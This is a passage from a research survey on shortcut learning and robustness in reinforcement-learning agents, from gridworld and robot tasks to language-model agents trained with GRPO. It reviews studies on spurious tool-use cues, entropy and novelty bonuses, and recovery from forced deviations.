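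$$P(s_{ab} \mid \operatorname{do}(s)) = \sum_G P(s_{ab} \mid s, G)\,P(G),$$

where $s_{ab}$ is the simplified state. In practice, the algorithm samples a limited number of graphs.

The table shows success rates on three robot tasks. The tests replaced a cube with a sphere, increased a table's friction, or added an immovable block and changed the other blocks' shapes and colours. GRADER is an earlier method that also learns a causal graph.

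| Method | Lift | Wipe | Stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 23.8% | 21.5% | 25.7% |
| GRADER | 88.9% | 81.6% | 86.9% |
| DSAP without state abstraction | 69.6% | 71.8% | 58.3% |
| DSAP with a deliberately wrong graph | 77.4% | 75.6% | 81.3% |
| DSAP | 94.6% | 96.9% | 89.9% |

The advantage over GRADER is clear on Wipe but only three points on Stack, where the standard deviations are about 9 to 11. Results are weaker with a wrong graph, which suggests that the causal structure itself helps. All three tests change the objects or the physics, so they measure generalisation to new conditions.

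DSAP would need suitable data to find the variable that a policy-induced shortcut leaves out. If an agent in Key2Door always fetches the key first, its location alone predicts whether the door will open. DSAP's graph learner penalises extra connections, so it would tend to omit the connection from the key to the door.

Wang and colleagues note that random behaviour often fails to reach important states in long tasks, and that a better policy gathers more useful data near the goal. This is true early in training, but after the policy settles, further improvement can narrow the data and hide connections that the graph should include. Keeping earlier data or adding deliberate detours would address both problems. The method also requires a state already divided into meaningful variables, which its designers consider its main limitation.

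### Which shortcuts each method can reach

None of these experiments moves a trained agent off its usual route in a familiar environment, so the judgements in the table are based partly on how the methods work. The middle column covers features the agent should ignore, and the last covers features it needs but has stopped using.

| Method | Irrelevant feature, such as a timer | Neglected feature, such as the T-Maze signal |
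|---|---|---|
| Invariance across policies | Can expose it if the policies differ in timing or route | Can expose it if some policies break the link |
| Feature mask | Removes it if the designer can identify it | Cannot restore it |
| Augmentation and salience | Can remove visual details that the alterations scramble | Cannot restore it |
| Hiding episode order | Can remove timers, but may also remove location | Cannot restore it |
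| Conditional independence | Can separate it from useful features | Can leave it available, but doesn't make the policy use it |
| Learned causal graph | Can exclude it if the graph is correct | Can retain it if the data contain exceptions |

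## Do these remedies carry over to language-model agents?

When a language model acts as an agent, its policy gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and its state is the text so far, including any tool output. In a common form of training, the model writes several answers to each question, a checker rewards the correct ones, and the update makes those answers more likely. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used variant of PPO, compares each answer's reward with the average across answers to the same question.

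GRPO resembles PPO in the T-Maze because it learns mainly from the current model's own answers. As the model settles on one way of solving a task, its samples contain fewer alternatives. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), for example, a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) found that models in training produced fewer distinct answers to maths problems than the original model did in the same number of attempts. This was true even of problems they had not yet solved, so the loss of variety had apparently spread from the solved ones.

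Unlike a gridworld agent, a language model starts with broad knowledge from earlier training and can reread everything in its transcript. But it may still learn to ignore useful information there, just as the T-Maze agents learned to ignore the signal even though they had access to it.

A similar shortcut could arise in office work. Suppose an agent always checks a customer's payment before it opens the shipping form. In its own runs, an open form implies that the customer has paid. If it takes over from an agent that skipped the check, it may ship the goods even though the transcript shows that nobody checked the payment.

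### Searching because of a tag

*Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most carefully controlled experiment on shortcuts in tool use. The researchers planted a correlation in the training data, then used GRPO to train the seven-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 questions. Half were factual questions that a web search helps to answer, and half were maths problems suited to a Python interpreter. In each training run, they attached one cue to every question of one type. The search-like cues were a line resembling a web-index entry, a "REFERENCE" tag, and an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags. None of them affects which tool a question needs.

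The researchers then gave the agent each test question with and without the cue. Any difference in behaviour must come from the cue, just as flipping the signal in the T-Maze agent's input isolated the signal's effect. The table shows how many percentage points the cue added to the rate of web searches on maths problems. The training problems also came from DeepMath, while GSM8K is a separate set. The last two columns show the effect of a remedy described below.

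| Cue | DeepMath | GSM8K | DeepMath, with penalty | GSM8K, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer tags | +21.7 | +9.5 | 0.0 | +0.3 |
| Web-index line | +19.9 | +39.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| "REFERENCE" tag | +7.7 | +20.1 | +0.2 | +0.1 |

In the most extreme case, the search rate was 40.1% with the cue and 0.9% without it. Accuracy on the same problems was 83.0% and 84.4%, so a test that scored only the answers would hardly have registered the problem. (With the answer tags, accuracy on GSM8K did fall, from 93.4% to 81.6%.)

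Code-like cues on the maths problems had no comparable effect on Python use. Yang and colleagues' explanation is that cues became triggers only for the tool that the agent had learned to use well. Over 30 training steps, accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on maths stayed between 45% and 50%.

The meaning of the cues also mattered. Code-like cues on the factual questions raised the search rate by at most 3.5 points, and search-like cues on the maths problems produced no shortcut either. The claim about competence rests on one random seed per run and only two tools, search and Python, which also differ in other ways. Training on easier maths until the agent used Python well would test the claim more directly.

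The remedy is a penalty of 0.5 for every tool call that a judge model, GPT-5 Nano, labels unnecessary. A correct answer earns 1, so two unnecessary calls cancel out that reward. The penalty brought the cue's effect to about zero without reducing accuracy on maths. The reported tests cover only maths problems, where a search is never needed, so they don't show whether the agent still searches when it should.

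As in CoinRun, the correlation is in the training data and holds whatever the agent does. An agent that explores more may sometimes skip the search on a factual question, but it can't add the cue to a maths problem. The penalty works by supervising the decision itself. Yang and colleagues tested neither exploration methods nor representation regularisation, and set the entropy bonus to zero.

They did test more varied data, by changing the share of cued questions that were factual. For the answer tags, the effect on DeepMath fell from 21.7 points at 100% to 12.1 at 90% and 11.7 at 80%, then disappeared at 70%. In CoinRun, counterexamples in just 2% of levels helped a great deal. A likely reason is that an agent that runs past the coin loses the reward, whereas an agent that searches unnecessarily often still answers correctly, so counterexamples do little to discourage the search.

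### Entropy bonuses

An entropy bonus is harder to use with a language model than in a gridworld. *TRE* (2026) explains that only a few of the possible next tokens make sense at any point, and the bonus moves probability towards the rest. The risk accumulates over a long answer. If each token has a probability $\epsilon$ of ruining an answer of $T$ tokens, the answer survives with probability

$$(1-\epsilon)^T.$$

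With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 512$, this is only 60%. At that length, *TRE* reports a 64.1% drop in performance with an entropy coefficient of 0.01. The problem is the same as in Cliff Walking, but with hundreds of steps along the edge.

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes how entropy collapses under ordinary GRPO but can explode when maximised directly. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) found that giving extra weight to tokens about which the model is uncertain often fails to prevent the collapse. According to *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), earlier work traced the collapse mainly to tokens whose probability and advantage are both high, and some remedies limit the updates on those tokens. That explanation resembles Suau's account of a policy that keeps reinforcing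 what it already does. But these papers address stable training and better reasoning scores, not recovery from a forced deviation.

Agents that act over many turns have a further problem, because the same network chooses both early and late actions. In *EPO*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that entropy in such agents can swing up and down rather than just collapse. Their method adds an entropy bonus over whole trajectories and penalises entropy that moves too far from its past average. On ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of science tasks, it raised PPO's average success rate from 38.4% to 96.8% on familiar task types and from 39.1% to 96.2% on held-out ones. The gain over GRPO was only about two points on familiar tasks and less on held-out ones.

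Entropy still fell from 1.2 to 0.3 during the stable runs, so the agent's behaviour became narrower. The task scores don't show how well it would perform if something forced it to depart from its usual behaviour.

### Novelty bonuses

Song, Kempe and Munos adapted UCB by rewarding final answers that the model had rarely given to a question. The simplest version helped the model solve more training problems but didn't reliably improve test scores. Subtracting a baseline, so that common answers received a negative signal, worked better. The evaluation measures how often at least one of several attempts is correct, and involves no forced deviation.

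A bonus based on counts of final answers also has a limitation for policy-induced shortcuts. In a T-Maze, the usual and unusual routes lead to the same correct goal, so the bonus would give the agent no reason to try the unusual one.

Other methods reward unfamiliar reasoning instead of unfamiliar answers. *Count Counts* (2025) uses a count-based bonus and filters it to discourage aimless exploration. *CDE* (2025) rewards text to which the model assigns low probability, but caps the bonus relative to the task reward and reduces it over training, so it may fade before a shortcut forms. A survey, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), warns that a model can raise some novelty scores by writing incoherent text. These bonuses are meant to improve reasoning performance, so the evidence for them is again task scores.

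In *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026) penalise the agent whenever it receives an observation it has already had in the same episode. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, invalid actions tend to produce the same failure message, so the penalty discourages invalid actions in general, not just repeats of one action. The penalty improved success rates and reduced invalid actions and loops in both ALFWorld and WebShop, a simulated online shop.

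Being able to get out of a loop is useful after a deviation, but these measurements come from ordinary runs. The penalty resets every episode, like E3B's bonus, but on a direct route every observation is new, so the agent incurs no penalty and has no incentive to leave the route.

### Varied training environments

Most work on varied environments also measures task scores. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) trained agents in one environment and tested them in others. Most agents improved in the unfamiliar environments, but still did much worse there than in the one they had trained in. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found that agents kept more of their ability in new domains if they had trained in environments with a lot of state information and long tasks.

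*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) made tool calls fail at random during training, with a probability of up to 10%. Agents tolerated occasional failures, but higher rates lowered their performance. The agents were tested without tool failures, so the results show how this training affects performance when tools work, but not whether it teaches agents to recover from failed calls.

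Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, tested whether a model could recover from tool failures that were absent from its training. They trained a three-billion-parameter model on tasks with typing errors, decoy tools and misleading tool descriptions. In the test, the model's first tool call always returned an error, such as a timeout, whatever the model had done. The model earned credit if it then made the correct call.

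This is a forced deviation, and the varied training helped. The forced error lowered accuracy by 23.1 percentage points for the model with varied training, compared with 31.5 for a model trained on clean tasks. Without errors, the two models were about equally accurate. The number of failures fell from 808 to 702. Failures where the model made no further call dropped from 380 to about 240, but failures where it made a wrong call rose from 428 to about 462. The model had become more persistent, as Zhou and colleagues suggest, but not necessarily better at choosing the right call.

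Their results also allow a comparison of models before and after reinforcement learning on clean tasks. The figures below are each model's normal accuracy minus its drop.

| Model | Before: normal → after forced error | After: normal → after forced error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 57.3% → 36.8% | 70.4% → 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 60.8% → 37.1% | 63.8% → 32.3% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 51.8% → 34.4% | 62.8% → 33.2% |

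All three models got better at the normal tasks and worse after a forced error. This pattern resembles the gridworld results, but the losses are small and come from variations on only 199 single-turn tasks. Imitation reduced accuracy after a forced error far more, to about 2% for a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model fine-tuned on clean examples.

### When a run goes off course

Other recent tests disturb different parts of the system. *AgentPerturb* (2026) alters agents' interactions in professional and tool-use tasks, measures the loss of performance and traces failures through the agent's steps. *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) disturbs the agent's network. Removing 20% of the channels in certain layers nearly eliminated an agent's success on WebShop. That test measures how well a policy tolerates damage,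 so it doesn't show how an intact policy responds to an unusual situation.

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) come closer to the gridworld experiments in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* by testing agents at several stages of training. In one test, a tool returned an empty result without explanation. Agents became less able to adapt as training went on, whether they had learned by reinforcement or imitation. Unfamiliarity alone can't explain the failures, since earlier versions of the same agents coped better. But the test doesn't identify what the agents had stopped attending to.

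When a tool returned an explicit instruction to use another tool, agents trained by reinforcement learning usually followed it, while those trained by imitation often carried on and invented a result. Both kinds of agent did badly when the researchers reversed the order in which two tools had to run, even though the documentation gave the new order. This suggests that the agents had learned a fixed sequence, although reversing the order also changes the environment, so the test is not purely a forced deviation.

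Lv and colleagues also tested varied data, though only for imitation. After 800 training steps, redirection to another tool lowered accuracy by 45.3 points, and reversed order lowered it by 28.0. Adding unexpected tool results and the right responses to the training data reduced the redirection loss to 3.2 points but left the reversed-order loss at 27.0. Rewording the tools' names and descriptions reduced the reversed-order loss to 10.6 points but the redirection loss only to 34.2. As with randomised environments, the benefit depended on what the researchers varied.

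Reinforcement learning can also improve recovery. In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025) interrupted 15 models partway through problems they could normally solve, inserted part of each model's own reasoning about a different problem, and let the model continue. On maths problems that every model could solve, the average success rate fell from 100% to 74.9%. The model with the best ordinary maths score, 82.6%, recovered only 33.4% of the time, while a much smaller model that scored 59.9% recovered 98.4% of the time.

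In a controlled experiment, Li and Goyal used GRPO to further train two models that had learned from another model's correct solutions. Recovery improved by 15.3–28.9%, much more than ordinary scores did. Li and Goyal suggest that reinforcement learning exposes a model to its own failed attempts and rewards it for correcting them. Training on a model's own samples may therefore help or harm recovery, depending on how narrow the model's earlier experience was.

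Li and Goyal also ran a test similar to relay evaluation, giving models the first part of a solution written by a stronger model. On the maths problems that all the tested models could rarely or never solve alone, none succeeded more than 9.2% of the time. These problems were beyond the models' usual ability, so the failures are weak evidence of a shortcut.

The interruptions did most harm at the start of the reasoning, where a model usually restates the question. When Li and Goyal kept the model's own first paragraph, recovery rose above 83.5% for all but two models. The restatement adds no information, because the question is still in the prompt. But in a model's own runs the restatement normally matches the question, so the model can rely on it and ignore the original. The inserted reasoning probably restates a different question, which would break that policy-induced correlation. Changing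 only the restatement would show whether the model follows it or the original question.
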